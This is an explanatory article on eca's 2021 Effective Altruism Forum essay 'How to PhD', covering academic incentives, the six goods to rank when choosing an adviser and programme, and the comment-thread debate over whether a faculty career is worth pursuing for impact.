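# "How to PhD" (2021): a biosecurity researcher's advice on doing a doctorate for impact

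## What the post is, and why it warns doctoral students

*How to PhD*, by eca (2021), gives advice on doctoral study to people who want their careers to do as much good as possible. Its pseudonymous author, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted it on 28 March 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement of that name. It drew 28 comments, some of the longest by eca. Eca's main claim is that academic rewards pull students away from what they came for, so they should decide what they want from a doctorate before they choose a programme, an adviser or a project.

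eca hedges this advice heavily. A note at the top promises some "obviously right stuff" and some "spicy takes", and the text that follows is, in eca's account, a set of considerations and in no sense a guide. The considerations come from planning one doctorate and from talking to other effective altruists who wanted one. Most of the experience behind them is in synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, and eca made no attempt to generalise beyond it. In other comments on the forum, which the site gathers under *All of eca's Comments + Replies*, the same user claims the trade of computational protein engineer and calls biosecurity "my focus area".

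One commenter asked which programme eca was in, for how long, and what eca had done there that other students neglect. In reply, eca agreed that such details would improve the essay but declined to add them, and offered to talk privately. Readers therefore have eca's conclusions but few of the events that led to them.

### How a laboratory PhD works

*Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), defines a research doctorate as a degree that prepares students to make original contributions to a field and requires a dissertation or equivalent project. In the laboratory sciences, students do that work in a research group run by a principal investigator (PI), who raises the group's money and usually advises its doctoral students. Effective Thesis, which advises students who want their research to do good,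 warns in *Choosing the right PhD supervisor for you* that this adviser will probably be the student's main mentor for several years and will affect the student's prospects after the degree.

MIT's programme in biological engineering, the discipline eca knows best, illustrates the order of events. In the autumn of the first year, faculty present their research to new students, who can also attend group meetings and do rotations, which are trial periods in a research group. MIT Biological Engineering's *Advisor Selection* explains that each student then names two preferred advisers between early December and early February, and the department chair tries to grant one of them within the limits of money and space. According to the catalogue entry for MIT's *Department of Biological Engineering*, students begin research before the end of the first year, sit an oral qualifying examination before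 December of the third, and need about five years in all.

Rotations vary from group to group. James Zou, a computational biologist profiled in *The 2025 ISCB Overton Prize Award*, works with each prospective student on a small project for two to three months so that both can judge whether their interests and research styles match.

Students show what they have done mainly through papers. According to *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool* (2025), an article on authorship disputes, the first and last authors get the most credit in biomedical research, and first authorship goes to whoever contributed most. The last author is usually the PI.

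eca puts the length of a PhD at three to seven years, and American figures fall in the upper half of that range. In NCSES's *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate*, the median for 2024 graduates was 5.8 years from entering a doctoral programme in the biological and biomedical sciences, and 5.7 years in computer science. British degrees tend to be shorter. Four years was the standard length for the British students in *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities* (2014), which compared one university in each country.

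A new biology PhD who wants to stay in research usually takes a postdoc, a temporary job mainly for further research training. NCSES found that postdocs still make up more than half of the definite job commitments American biology PhDs report at graduation, though the share has fallen by 18 percentage points in twenty years. After one or more postdocs, some people get a junior faculty post and work for a few more years towards tenure, a permanent academic job. eca estimates that it takes ten to fifteen years to get from the start of the PhD to tenure.

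Most biomedical PhDs never get a tenure-track post. Hijara, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Becoming Biomedical Faculty*, report that 15% get one within six years of graduating. *From goal to outcome* (2023), which followed 654 biomedical graduates for ten years, found that 24% were in tenure-track posts by the end. Yet about 60% of postdocs expected such a post, according to surveys cited in *A structured curriculum supporting biomedical trainees’ transition into independent academic positions* (2024).

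Competition on this scale makes publications important. Many universities judge faculty for tenure and promotion by measures that rest mostly on citations of peer-reviewed papers, according to *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool*. The academic incentives eca writes about are the rewards, chiefly publications and prestige, that decide who advances in this system. Even a student who doesn't want to become a professor works among people who depend on those rewards, and for a PI whose grants depend on them too.

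### What eca wants a career to do

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Its members often distinguish direct work, which aims to solve a problem itself, from building "career capital", the skills, contacts and reputation that make a person more useful later. A PhD student usually gives up years of direct work to build career capital, hoping to have a larger effect afterwards. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future and so to preventing catastrophes, have an extra reason to worry about this delay, because a catastrophe could happen before they can use their training.

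eca works on catastrophic risks from biology. In another forum comment eca gives an example of a question from the field: how could the world get screening of DNA synthesis in place before desktop machines for making DNA become widespread? Screening here means checking what people order for dangerous sequences. An answer needs some science, but it also needs engineering and a good deal of persuasion of companies and governments, and much of that would earn a doctoral student no papers.

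Before giving any advice, eca discloses the views behind it. eca thinks effective altruists should do a lot more hands-on work, such as founding organisations, engineering systems and making scientific progress, than most people in the movement would probably recommend. eca also thinks policy matters, and credibility with policymakers and other "fancy people types" is a substantial part of eca's reason for doing a PhD. eca is unenthusiastic about young longtermists seeking faculty positions, "basically at all", but grants that reasonable people argue for it.

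How far a reader should follow the rest of the essay depends partly on these views. Someone who means to start an organisation soon loses a lot by spending six years on a doctorate, and gains little from a long list of publications. Someone who wants to run a university laboratory needs those publications, so following the incentives may be a sensible plan. eca told a commenter that the essay was meant to make PhD students more strategic, and that its doubts about faculty careers were incidental. Still, the warnings have more force for people who share those doubts.

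### Three costs of a doctorate

eca's diagnosis concerns what academic incentives do to a student's judgement, what a student loses by spending years away from other effective altruists, and what a doctorate fails to teach.

The essay's fiercest language is about incentives, which eca calls "nefarious and horrible and will poison your brain", adding that this happens to the best people. A student might arrive wanting to build a technology that would limit a pandemic. The people around the student admire and reward work that publishes well, so the student picks a project that will do so, and gradually comes to believe that this project is what will limit the pandemic. When a commenter asked whether the advice was simply to avoid chasing publications, eca replied, "Publishing good papers is not the problem, deluding yourself is." A student may optimise hard for papers, so long as the student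 knows why and doesn't give one reason for a project while acting on another.

This makes the claim hard to check from outside, because a researcher who knowingly puts career first can publish the same papers as one who wrongly believes they are serving their ideals. Hijara and colleagues, who studied 40 biomedical scientists on their way to research-intensive faculty posts, quote a postdoc they call Bruce. A friend on the job market had advised Bruce to pick whichever project would be more "marketable" in three or four years. Bruce concentrated on developing such a project and was quite open about the reason, so the incentive plainly shaped the choice of research without any self-deception.

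The evidence is better on whether people's goals change during training. In a companion paper, also under the title *Becoming Biomedical Faculty*, Jones, Hijara and colleagues (2026) drew on 393 interviews, mostly yearly, with the same 40 people. Twenty-one of the 40 wanted a research-intensive faculty post throughout, 12 came to want it more, and seven dropped the goal and later returned to it. The team had earlier found that most biomedical graduate students change their career goals several times before they finish, and other studies they cite show that many lose interest in becoming PIs.

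So a PhD does often change what people want, but frequently by making them want a faculty job less. That fits poorly with a picture of students turning steadily into what eca calls status monsters, but it does not refute the warning. A student can give up on a faculty job and still choose projects for their prestige, and a sample of only people who got the job cannot show how many others the incentives led astray. Eca's evidence for the self-deception itself is personal, drawn from watching colleagues and, by eca's own admission, from eca's own choices.

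The second danger, eca argues, is that doctoral students not only forgo direct work but also risk losing relationships and knowledge specific to effective altruism. They could come out "stupider and less useful" than they went in, five years behind everyone else in how they think about the problems. eca gives no cases or figures for this, and the argument holds only if the useful knowledge changes quickly and spreads mostly through personal contact, and if the student lets that contact lapse. Because students have some control over whether they stay in contact, eca recommends maintaining and strengthening ties with people in or near the movement. eca expects those ties to help against the incentives too, presumably because a friend outside the laboratory is more likely to ask what a project is for.

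The remaining complaint is that a PhD prolongs the "perpetual childhood" of Western education. eca finds people who have just finished a PhD a little "less grown up", on average, than people of the same age who spent those years on direct work. The PhDs have missed practice at taking sole responsibility for a real problem. A doctoral student has a PI to fall back on, and can aim at substitutes for solving the problem, such as impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. eca also thinks most PhDs teach too little about managing people, how effective organisations work, and how to tell when a task is no longer worth one's time.

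The real problems eca has in mind don't have to be grand. In a different discussion, about what people might work on together, eca suggested almost anything challenging and collaborative that has no existing playbook, as long as it makes people act as if they were solving a real problem instead of playing a toy game.

The comparison between people of the same age is, again, one person's impression. It also mixes the effect of the PhD with differences between the people who choose one and those who don't. People who go straight into direct work may have been readier to take charge at 22. The interviews by Hijara and colleagues give a more mixed picture of ownership. They judged that 23 of their 40 scientists already showed high independence in graduate school, meaning they had the skill, the opportunity and the wish to design original projects. Others described PIs who assigned their projects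 or controlled their work. Laurie, another pseudonym, had some independence as a doctoral student but still reached the postdoc without ever having thought of a project and carried it through to publication. All 40 went on to become faculty, so the share of independent students among all PhDs may well be lower. How much responsibility a student gets seems to depend a great deal on the PI, so eca's complaint is accurate for only some laboratories.

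### Spend less time, or choose the incentives

Given these drawbacks, eca concludes that a student can either spend as little time as possible in a PhD or be "exceedingly deliberate" about which incentives to follow and which to resist.

Shortening the doctorate reduces all of its drawbacks, since each grows with the years. It is also the harder option to carry out, at least in the United States, where the median biology doctorate takes 5.8 years and a three-year one is rare. At MIT, a student might not yet have taken the qualifying examination by the start of the third year. A British programme comes closer to what eca has in mind.

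The deliberate student may stay as long as anyone else, but knows which rewards are worth having. A student whose plan requires a strong publication record pursues one wholeheartedly, while one who needs only the degree does what the programme demands and puts the remaining effort elsewhere. Good intentions alone make it hard to resist incentives that work unnoticed, so eca advises settling on a goal early, "before the poison seeps in", and recalling the danger every day.

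However, a goal fixed that early may be wrong. One commenter, who was preparing for graduate school, said that planning for it had made their views far more sophisticated. They expected those views to keep changing, and refining their ideas about what to work on was one of their reasons for going. eca agreed that a PhD could be a good place to learn to reason backwards from a problem to the work that would solve it, but added that people could also learn this by working with those who do it best. A student who changes direction in the third year therefore has to work out whether the new goal comes from learning more about the problem or from adopting the goals of the people around them. An early record of what they hoped to get from the degree would at least give them something to compare the new goal with.

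eca names the points at which such a goal should guide a student: which schools to apply to, how to approach PIs, which rotations to do, which laboratory to join, and which projects and collaborators to take on. The essay sets no general rules for these decisions, because eca thinks they depend entirely on context. It offers instead a list of six goods, among them skill, credentials and a network, for students to rank before they decide.

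## Choosing an adviser, a programme and projects by what the PhD is for

The six goods are Skill, Process, Network, Credential, Publication and Urgency. eca asks students how much they care about each, and which they would give up entirely for another.

Skill means a technical skillset or a body of specialist knowledge that is hard to learn elsewhere. Process is the more general ability to take research from a new idea to a finished result without supervision. eca advises people who can already do this to put their effort elsewhere, but thinks learning it is valuable for anyone else who wants to do technical work. eca also thinks part of this ability carries over between subjects, which would explain why some people can answer questions in several fields. One commenter thought the list lacked research taste, or judgement about which problems are worth working on, and called it perhaps the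 most important part of a PhD. eca had meant Process to include it.

A Network, in eca's sense, consists of technical researchers whom the student can rely on later. Someone who founds a company will hire from it. It also matters in fields like synthetic biology, where much of the know-how is tacit and learned by working together. A technical student heading for policy gets less from such a network and would usually do better to meet policy people at conferences and fellowships.

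Credential and Publication are both about reputation, but with different audiences. Credential covers the degree, the university's fame, and awards that people outside the field recognise. It matters in policy, advocacy and other public-facing work, and in older pharmaceutical companies. Publication means looking impressive to other technical people, which helps in academia, in technical EA work, and in industries such as software and AI where degrees matter less.

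Urgency is how much the student cares about having an impact soon, so it is a preference rather than something a university can supply. A student can act on it by finishing as fast as possible, or by joining a laboratory whose research is already useful and staying for years.

eca warns against being "greedy", which means wanting all six. Some people start a PhD to keep every career open and therefore look for one that provides everything. The trouble is that the goods compete for the same years: months spent learning a difficult technique are months without a paper. eca accepts that a student may never have to make a particular sacrifice, and some laboratories do offer several goods at once. But eca thinks it hugely useful to know in advance what one would give up if forced to choose.

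### Kevin and Anita

eca illustrates the ranking with two invented people, both longtermists in biosecurity. Kevin has a bioengineering degree, helped to lead his university's EA group, and has spent a year doing research and operations at a young EA organisation. He has noticed a shortage of people who can run an organisation and also understand the science well enough to make strategic decisions. He would like to join an EA organisation or, given a good opportunity, start one. His advisers think he has the skills, but they warn that policymakers may not take him as seriously with only a bachelor's degree. They also encourage him to find a backup, and a career in policy would suit him. A PhD would help with both plans.

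Four of the goods hardly matter for Kevin. Policymakers won't read his papers, he doesn't need to be good at research, and the people he should get to know work in EA and policy. eca adds that it doesn't matter exactly which skills he learns. eca gives the remaining two goods, Urgency and Credential, weights of 70% and 30%. Because Kevin could already be doing useful work, he should do the degree only if he can finish it quickly or if it is especially prestigious.

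Dismissing Skill is hard to reconcile with the shortage Kevin noticed, since technical know-how was half of what was missing. Presumably eca thinks Kevin's first degree and later work will give him enough of it. eca also doesn't consider a master's degree, which might satisfy the same policymakers in much less time.

Anita's case is harder. She and her advisers believe she can do the most good as an academic, because too few people in the community could lead research on particular therapeutic countermeasures (treatments for the diseases that worry biosecurity researchers). As an undergraduate she did very successful research in bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data, and was first author of a paper in *Nature*. If she doesn't get a faculty post, she plans to join a laboratory doing related work and persuade it to develop the technology she thinks is important.

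Anita has already led a project from conception to publication in *Nature*, so she has little need for Process. She cares more about what other scientists think than about the honours that impress policymakers, so she drops Credential too. Urgency matters to her, but she probably can't do everything else she wants in three years, so she compromises on speed.

Choosing among the remaining three is harder. Without publications she has no chance of a faculty job, but she has a good backup plan, and she worries that the need to keep publishing could trap her in a less useful field. She would rather give up the academic career than work on a useless technology. Her research so far has all been computational, while the countermeasures need laboratory experiments that depend on tacit knowledge, so her first priority is a laboratory that can teach her those skills. If she turns out to be bad at experiments,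 she will return to bioinformatics and cultivate collaborators who are good at them. She will pursue papers only after that, betting that her record and the faster pace of bioinformatics will produce enough of them. eca gives her 70% for Skill and Network together and 30% for Publication.

eca doubts the plan even so. A footnote explains that Anita is there mostly because many smart people think academia is worth pursuing, whereas eca's own view is that it "almost always isn't". eca tried to write a case that could be persuasive, but would probably still urge a real Anita to start or join a company or other organisation working on the technology.

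### What the weights can and cannot do

eca says that both sets of percentages are made up, and offers no formula for applying them. The simplest way to use them is a weighted average. The following example is not eca's, and its scores are invented. Suppose Kevin can choose between a short, little-known programme and a long, famous one, and scores each out of ten on the two goods he cares about.

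| Programme | Urgency | Credential | Kevin's weights (70% Urgency, 30% Credential) | Weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, little-known | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Long, famous | 3 | 10 | 5.1 | 7.9 |

With Kevin's weights, the short programme scores 7.5 (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4), and he should take it. Someone with the opposite priorities should take the famous one. The two programmes tie at 6.5 when the weights are equal, so Kevin would make the same choice whether he gave Urgency 55% or 90%. Here he only needs to know which good matters more to him. If the programmes were closer in quality, the exact weights would matter more, and he would have less reason to trust the answer.

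An average score is a poor fit for Anita's reasoning because a high score on one benefit can make up for a low score on another. She would refuse to spend her career on a useless technology, however many papers it promised. Network would also matter more to her if her experiments failed. She would have to rule out the unacceptable options before scoring the rest, then score them again after trying laboratory work.

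The same method can help students choose a project. Effective Thesis' *Navigating Your PhD Topic Choice* advises students to collect at least 20 research questions and score them on weighted factors, such as whether anyone else will do the work and what the student would learn from it. The guide presents the ranking as guidance and a way for students to clarify their intuitions.

### Working backwards from a problem

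In the comments, eca says a student should set such priorities by starting with a problem, thinking of possible solutions, and working out what would have to happen for those solutions to become real. Only then should the student decide what to do with a PhD. Eca thinks it is less useful to ask in general whether to go into "academia" or "industry", because the answer depends on what the particular solution needs.

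Solving a scientific problem takes good questions, ways to break them down, project management, people, equipment and money, among other things. eca suggests finding out which of these is scarce enough to keep the work from starting, then using the PhD to get it. Someone without a research agenda could spend the degree developing one. Someone who has an agenda but knows nobody to recruit could concentrate on building a network.

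DirectedEvolution, the commenter who had developed their views while preparing for graduate school, replied that working out which problems to solve and how to solve them takes quite a bit of time. Someone who hasn't yet found the right problem has good reason to favour Process, or a programme with rotations, over a narrow skill that may prove irrelevant.

DirectedEvolution did endorse the underlying method, and thought people should apply it to resources as well as solutions. Before pursuing a PhD or a tenured post, they should be able to explain how it would give them the means and freedom to work on their problem. Many people instead reason by association that they need a PhD because scientists solve important problems and most scientists have PhDs.

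### Six strategies

eca sketches six strategies, each for a student who puts two goods first and is willing to sacrifice the others. They are made up, though eca thinks some come close to approaches that seem to work.

**Skill + Process.** eca advises this student to choose a mentor and group already working in the right niche, with a record of solid rather than flashy research, over a more famous university. The degree can take as long as it needs to, and eca says nothing about courses. Rotations are especially valuable because the student can try several groups before committing. eca also suggests writing to current and former members of a group, or to people in other laboratories at the same institution, and asking the PI about previous mentoring relationships. It is a good sign if junior members have started their own projects and become first authors, and a bad sign if either never happens.

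Effective Thesis likewise gives students' accounts of a supervisor more weight than meetings with the supervisor, and it ranks an excellent supervisor above a prestigious university. Some survey evidence supports choosing this way. *Choosing to succeed?* (Pavliuk and Zhuchkova, 2025) analysed answers from 1,796 doctoral students at Russian universities. Those who had relied more on a supervisor's expertise in their subject, or on a good record of supervision, reported fewer difficulties with the supervisor and more confidence about finishing. Those who had relied more on a good personal relationship reported fewer difficulties but no more confidence. However, the survey took place after students had chosen and missed everyone who had dropped out, so it can't show that choosing well caused the better outcomes.

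Advisers disagree more about how narrowly to choose by topic. In *How to Pick a Graduate Advisor*, the Stanford neurobiologist Barres (2013) tells students never to pick an adviser solely because of an exact research topic. He cared only about whether the adviser was a good scientist and a good mentor, and thought he would have been just as happy studying the kidney as the brain. This advice is sensible for someone who wants to become a successful researcher, but it suits Anita less well because she wants one particular technology to exist. Effective Thesis suggests a compromise in which the main supervisor is expert in the method and open to the topic, and a second supervisor knows the topic.

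The **fast version of Credential + Urgency** is the obvious plan for Kevin. He would look for a well-known programme with the fewest required years and the lightest class and publication requirements. He would publish the required papers as fast as he could and do only enough coursework to pass. Once the papers were finished, or while he was waiting on them, he would spend almost all his time volunteering on the EA projects that seemed most valuable. eca doesn't describe the right adviser for this plan. According to Effective Thesis, early-career academics generally have more reason to graduate students quickly, so a junior PI might suit him.

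In the slow version of **Credential + Urgency**, the student finds an adviser who will allow work the student would almost have chosen to do anyway, and so begins having an impact during the degree. eca's example is a student who thinks there should be more papers arguing against some dual-use technology, meaning one that can be used for harm as well as good. A university affiliation gives such papers credibility they would otherwise lack. The student stays as long as this seems roughly the best thing to do, then graduates. The plan works only if the adviser really does allow this freedom, and eca warns, in capital letters, against getting sucked into publishing incentives. Effective Thesis notes that established academics often allow more autonomy, so they are more likely to suit this plan.

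**Urgency + Process.** A student can learn to do research in one field and use that skill in another if the two involve similar kinds of work. eca advises a student with these priorities to choose a good research mentor in a field structured like the eventual one. Fields differ in how settled they are and in whether people make progress mostly by thinking, searching recent papers or doing lab work. Side projects in EA research let the student do something useful early and check that the research methods work on the real problems. The student spends as little time as possible on anything else, which would include most coursework. The length of the programme doesn't matter so long as the student watches for better opportunities and commits in advance to dropping out if a compelling one appears. Deciding this early should help, because after four years it is tempting to stay just to get the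 degree. A student who leaves loses the Credential, which this strategy doesn't require.

**Publication + Urgency.** eca suggests that this student consider working as a research assistant instead of doing a PhD, if the job offers real freedom and not just grunt work. Either way, the student picks projects almost entirely by how well they will publish, after a light check that the projects don't speed up dangerous technology. Mentors and collaborators matter only if they help produce papers. A student who is short of ideas can ask other effective altruists for publishable ones they don't expect to pursue.

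In the last sketch, **Network + Skill**, eca's boldest advice on advisers is to apply to the laboratory whose former members do the most impressive things, "even if the PI is notoriously bad or absentee". eca expects people to learn by working with the best colleagues, so the student should form close friendships in the group, collaborate widely, and take on side projects. The plan has no target length and doesn't involve courses.

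### Should anyone join a good group under a bad PI?

Research on how students learn gives eca's advice some support. In *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues followed 336 biology PhD students at 53 American universities. Each year the students submitted a sole-authored piece of scientific writing, which two raters scored on twelve research skills, such as designing experiments and drawing conclusions from results. Students' odds of improving steadily over four years were 4.2 times as high where postdocs took an active part in laboratory discussions. No aspect of the PI's mentoring that the study measured made a significant difference.

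Bench work seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States*, 26 of 32 students said they learned their techniques mainly from postdocs or more senior students.

These findings are a better reason to choose a lively group than a famous one. Feldon and colleagues found no benefit from having postdocs in the laboratory unless they joined in. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.1), and the raters judged writing, not experiments.

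Impressive alumni are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are only the students who did well. Effective Thesis cites a finding that students of future prizewinners were almost six times as likely to become stars as equally talented students of other scientists. But Roberta Sinatra, who studies scientific careers, told Chemistry World that this research left out students who never published or who quit early.

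Sinatra later helped to fill that gap with *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), which traced the careers of chemists, physicists and neuroscientists who had trained by 1995. It counted people as surviving in academia if they went on to train at least one student of their own. Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave* reports that among physicists in 1990, 61% of those from small groups survived, compared with 33% of those from large ones. The survivors from large groups had more citations and more students than other survivors. So a big laboratory could have an impressive list of alumni even though most of its students left research. Students of more productive mentors were also less likely to survive, and Xing and colleagues suspect that busy mentors give each student too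 little attention.

Barres recommends asking for a list of all of a PI's former trainees and their current jobs, and says that the share who reach academic posts can range from 70% to 10% or less among PIs in the same department. A student who wants a network for founding a company, though, may be glad to find that labmates have left for industry.

eca's phrase also joins two quite different kinds of PI. An absent one may be tolerable. Effective Thesis says that postdocs and senior students can provide informal supervision when a supervisor has little time, and some of the future faculty whom Jones and colleagues interviewed described coping with a PI's limited availability as part of becoming independent.

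Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How does supervisor support shape PhD students' learning experience?*, examined time with a supervisor and quality of supervision separately, using a survey of 3,785 students in 107 countries. Students who saw their supervisor for one to three hours a week were more satisfied with their PhD than those who had less than an hour. That difference almost disappeared after accounting for the quality of the relationship and the guidance. Time may matter more than this suggests, because good guidance takes time. Students also rated both their supervisors and their PhDs, so unhappy ones may have marked down both. Even so, the results suggest that students lose more from bad supervision than from having less time with their supervisor.

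A notoriously bad PI can do harm that good colleagues can't repair. An editorial in Nature (2025), based on the same survey, reports that about 43% of the students had faced discrimination or harassment, most often bullying or general mistreatment. In around four in ten bullying cases, the student named the supervisor. Barres describes advisers who make two students compete on one project or leave students' papers on their desks for years, and says that most students treated this way don't survive in science.

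An absent PI would be a particular risk for Anita. Her priorities are Skill and Network, but she also wants a faculty job, which requires published papers and a good letter of recommendation, and the PI has a large say in both. A future founder who needs neither could more reasonably accept an absent PI, after checking that the postdocs talk to the students.

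## Do academic incentives spoil research, and is a faculty career worth it?

Planning a PhD this defensively makes most sense if academic incentives are unusually harmful. Adam Gleave, then a fourth-year machine learning PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most detailed objection in the comments. His experience had been quite different from eca's, though he didn't know whether that was because of his field, his programme or his personality.

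### Is academia worse than anywhere else?

Gleave had worked in quantitative finance, industrial AI laboratories and academic AI research, and had found serious problems with incentives in all three. Even finance had them, although incentives should be easy to set there because the goal is to make money and a firm can check every day whether it is doing so. Gleave knew of a firm that based pay on each group's profit divided by the risk of its strategies, and measured each group's risk separately. Groups agreed to swap strategies with one another, so each looked less risky and earned more, while the firm as a whole still held the same strategies.

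Suppose two groups each expect a profit of 10 with a risk (the standard deviation of their profit) of 10, and their results are independent. Each scores 10/10 = 1. If they swap half their strategies, each still expects a profit of 10, but good and bad luck partly cancel out and the risk falls to √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. Each now scores 1.4. The firm pays more, even though its total profit is still 20 and its total risk is still √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1.

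Research is harder to reward than trading. An agenda can take years to pay off, and the best ones are often so risky that someone can make good bets and still fail several times. Gleave thought a PhD handled this fairly well. PhD students are hard to fire, and some advisers let them work on almost anything. They have three to five years, then have to convince a panel of experts they picked themselves that the work deserves a doctorate. Many students goof off, which Gleave took as a sign of how weak the incentives are.

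He accepted that some valuable work doesn't suit academia, such as work that falls between disciplines or that explains existing research without adding to it. He also thought the job market put pressure on students to publish and make a name for themselves. But a company may want flashy results, and the funders of independent researchers also want publications or other signs of progress. He advised first deciding what to work on, then finding a place where the incentives happen to allow it, even if for the wrong reasons.

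eca agreed with much of this and had meant the essay to illustrate that kind of planning. But eca still thought academic incentives deserved a special warning because they are "sneakier". Someone who works for a company knows that its managers have other goals than doing good. In biological engineering, by contrast, eca had seen people say that project B mattered more than project A, then put far more work into A, which happened to be very publishable.

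eca also suspected that biology was worse than machine learning in this respect. A machine learning researcher can win prestige with a widely read preprint, a paper posted before peer review, or by contributing to a popular open-source library. A biologist needs a paper in a high-impact journal, ideally *Science* or *Nature*.

They disagreed mainly about the alternatives. eca pointed out that a researcher can ask an altruistic funder for money, find collaborators and, if it seems useful, start an organisation. Because such a funder also wants the problem solved, eca thought academia and companies looked "extremely misaligned" in comparison, even though a university offers resources that an independent researcher would miss.

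Gleave knew this alternative from the funder's side, because he helped the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, assess applications. He thought EA funders were much better than most of academia at picking important problems, and better at asking whether a successful project would help. But he thought most of them were worse at judging how well someone was carrying out the research. He spent at most a tenth as much time on an applicant as an academic adviser would spend on a student. He saw only the final write-up and perhaps interviewed the person, so if a project failed, he could hardly tell whether the idea was wrong or the researcher had carried it out badly. An adviser sees how the project develops and how the student responds to setbacks.

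That is a good answer to eca, because a funder who shares a researcher's goals still has to decide whom to keep funding. It matters less for people who can already run a project well without supervision. Gleave conceded that academics can fool themselves about how free they are and so absorb the incentives. He added that people also overrate projects because they find them interesting or have already spent years on them, which could happen outside academia too.

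### Eca's own paper

One commenter agreed with eca that the danger was self-deception rather than publishing itself. The commenter compared popular research to a trade, in which researchers work on what their field values and the field becomes more willing to listen to the rest of their work.

It can be hard to tell such a trade from a delusion, even when the trade is your own. Asked for examples of people justifying harmful projects, eca described machine learning researchers who want to make AI safe but mostly make it more capable, and biologists who want to reduce risks but publish highly dual-use technology. "I know this happens because I've done it," eca added. eca's most successful paper at the time, in *Nature Methods*, was "pretty much entirely capabilities accelerating". eca was still unsure whether writing it had been right, and thought that depended on whether eca later used the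 credibility it brought to do something really good.

Other people report mixed experiences. One reader said academic incentives had poisoned their brain during their PhD, which they had noticed only a month before commenting. A Cambridge graduate in Bayesian statistics and infectious disease epidemiology later sided with Gleave on the forum, saying that the academics they had worked with didn't respond strongly to incentives, though the graduate had no experience of industry for comparison. People who have deceived themselves may not know it, so students who report no problem in their own work are weak evidence. The Cambridge graduate's account is somewhat better evidence because it describes colleagues, but neither account can show how common the problem is.

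### Can an adviser teach research taste?

The commenter who thought research taste was missing from eca's list believed students get it mainly from their adviser. They quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who describes students learning from their adviser's face whether an idea is exciting or dull. Another commenter replied that any research can develop taste, and that an adviser's taste is geared towards academic rewards. eca agreed, having met people with excellent academic taste but very bad taste in EA research.

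Older colleagues may also influence which ideas students consider. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* reports that as the average age of a team or field rises, its ideas age even faster, and young people face pressure to adopt older ones. An older idea may still be more useful, though.

In *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* (2022), technicalities asked the forum whether a PhD improves taste at all. technicalities guessed that a PhD had a 70% chance of improving a student's taste if the adviser had good taste and was available, and a 20% chance otherwise. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put both figures at about 95% for students at Berkeley, if any improvement counted. He thought students could also learn from one another, and from trying many ideas and seeing what happened.

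These guesses differ less than they seem to, because technicalities was thinking of roughly the world's top 200 universities and agreed with Shah about Berkeley. A harder test would be whether a PhD improves taste more than four years of independent research alongside a full-time job. The post proposed finding people who were undecided about a PhD offer and randomly assigning them to accept or decline it. Nobody in the discussion cited good evidence, so the value of an adviser's taste remains a matter of opinion.

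### The case against becoming a professor

A commenter called bhalperin liked the essay but told readers to ignore its advice against academia. bhalperin reasoned that anyone who takes the time to read such a post is unusual and, like Anita, probably has a decent chance of succeeding there. eca disagreed, having advised at least ten excellent effective altruists interested in PhDs, none of whom had a record like Anita's.

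eca had seen leading laboratories at Harvard and MIT since about 2015, and thought that for each person who got a faculty job, perhaps five others were at least as talented and had equally compelling research. The person who got the job had a risky project that happened to work out and was good at selling it. eca called the route to a faculty job a 10 to 15 year "crapshoot", and wrote that even those who get one "approximately can't" do directly useful work until they have tenure. By then their field may no longer matter, and eca had heard that changing fields along the way hurts a candidate's chances.

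eca also doubted the value of the prize. A private research organisation might be at least as good a place to develop technology. If the aim is to be a credible public voice, eca thought that most people who could get tenure could also write three excellent books in the time a PhD and postdoc take. A movement that needs professors might do better to win over existing ones, as some students had already done with their PIs. eca suggested that anyone about to stake 15 years on an academic career first spend one year testing that idea.

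eca did name conditions under which academia would make sense. The problems might not be urgent, the incentives might be better than they seem, or people who could become professors might have few other good options. The movement might also badly need something only professors have. Some people are simply very motivated by academic status, and eca counted that as a reason to go, but a separate one from impact.

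### The case for academia

A commenter who posts as "so" and works on longtermist biological risk replied that every kind of institution has constraints. Academics must satisfy mainstream scientific taste, companies must make money, and non-profits must find funders and staff. "so" said academia seemed best for problems that take 10 to 20 years, because it offers expert colleagues and can draw on money and recruits from outside EA. "so" tentatively suggested sending people to academia, industry and non-profit research in a ratio of 4:4:1. Academics would make the fundamental advances, companies would turn them into defensive products, and non-profits would do the work that neither could.

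In support, "so" listed tools against COVID-19 that came from academic research, including DNA sequencing methods, mRNA vaccines and PCR, the technique for copying DNA that many tests use. PCR is a poor example because Kary Mullis invented it at a company, Cetus. The list also has only successes, so it can't show how often academic research succeeds. But the list does make it hard to claim that academia produces nothing useful for biosecurity.

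Gleave questioned whether junior professors have as little freedom as eca thought. He said that in computer science the hardest part is getting hired, and that teaching and administration get in the way of research both before and after tenure. He cited figures showing that 65% to 90% of candidates got tenure at several universities, and guessed 80% for the best computer science departments. A typical junior professor could therefore spend some time on unpopular topics, though not on something nobody in the department or elsewhere cared about.

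These tenure rates don't remove much of the risk, because most of it comes before the tenure decision. If five equally good people miss out for every one who gets a faculty job, a strong candidate has about a one in six chance of being hired. With an 80% chance of tenure after that, the chance of getting both the job and tenure is about 13%. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines eca's impression of biology with Gleave's guess about computing.

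The argument about careers stems from disagreements about how strongly incentives shape what people study, how much publishable work differs from useful work, and how much fields differ.

### Does tenure change what people study?

If the pursuit of tenure distorts research, professors should behave differently once they have it. eca mentioned a "tenure switch", in which people suddenly change direction, and passed on an unverified story about a Harvard economist. Gleave hadn't noticed much of this in computer science and wanted hard data.

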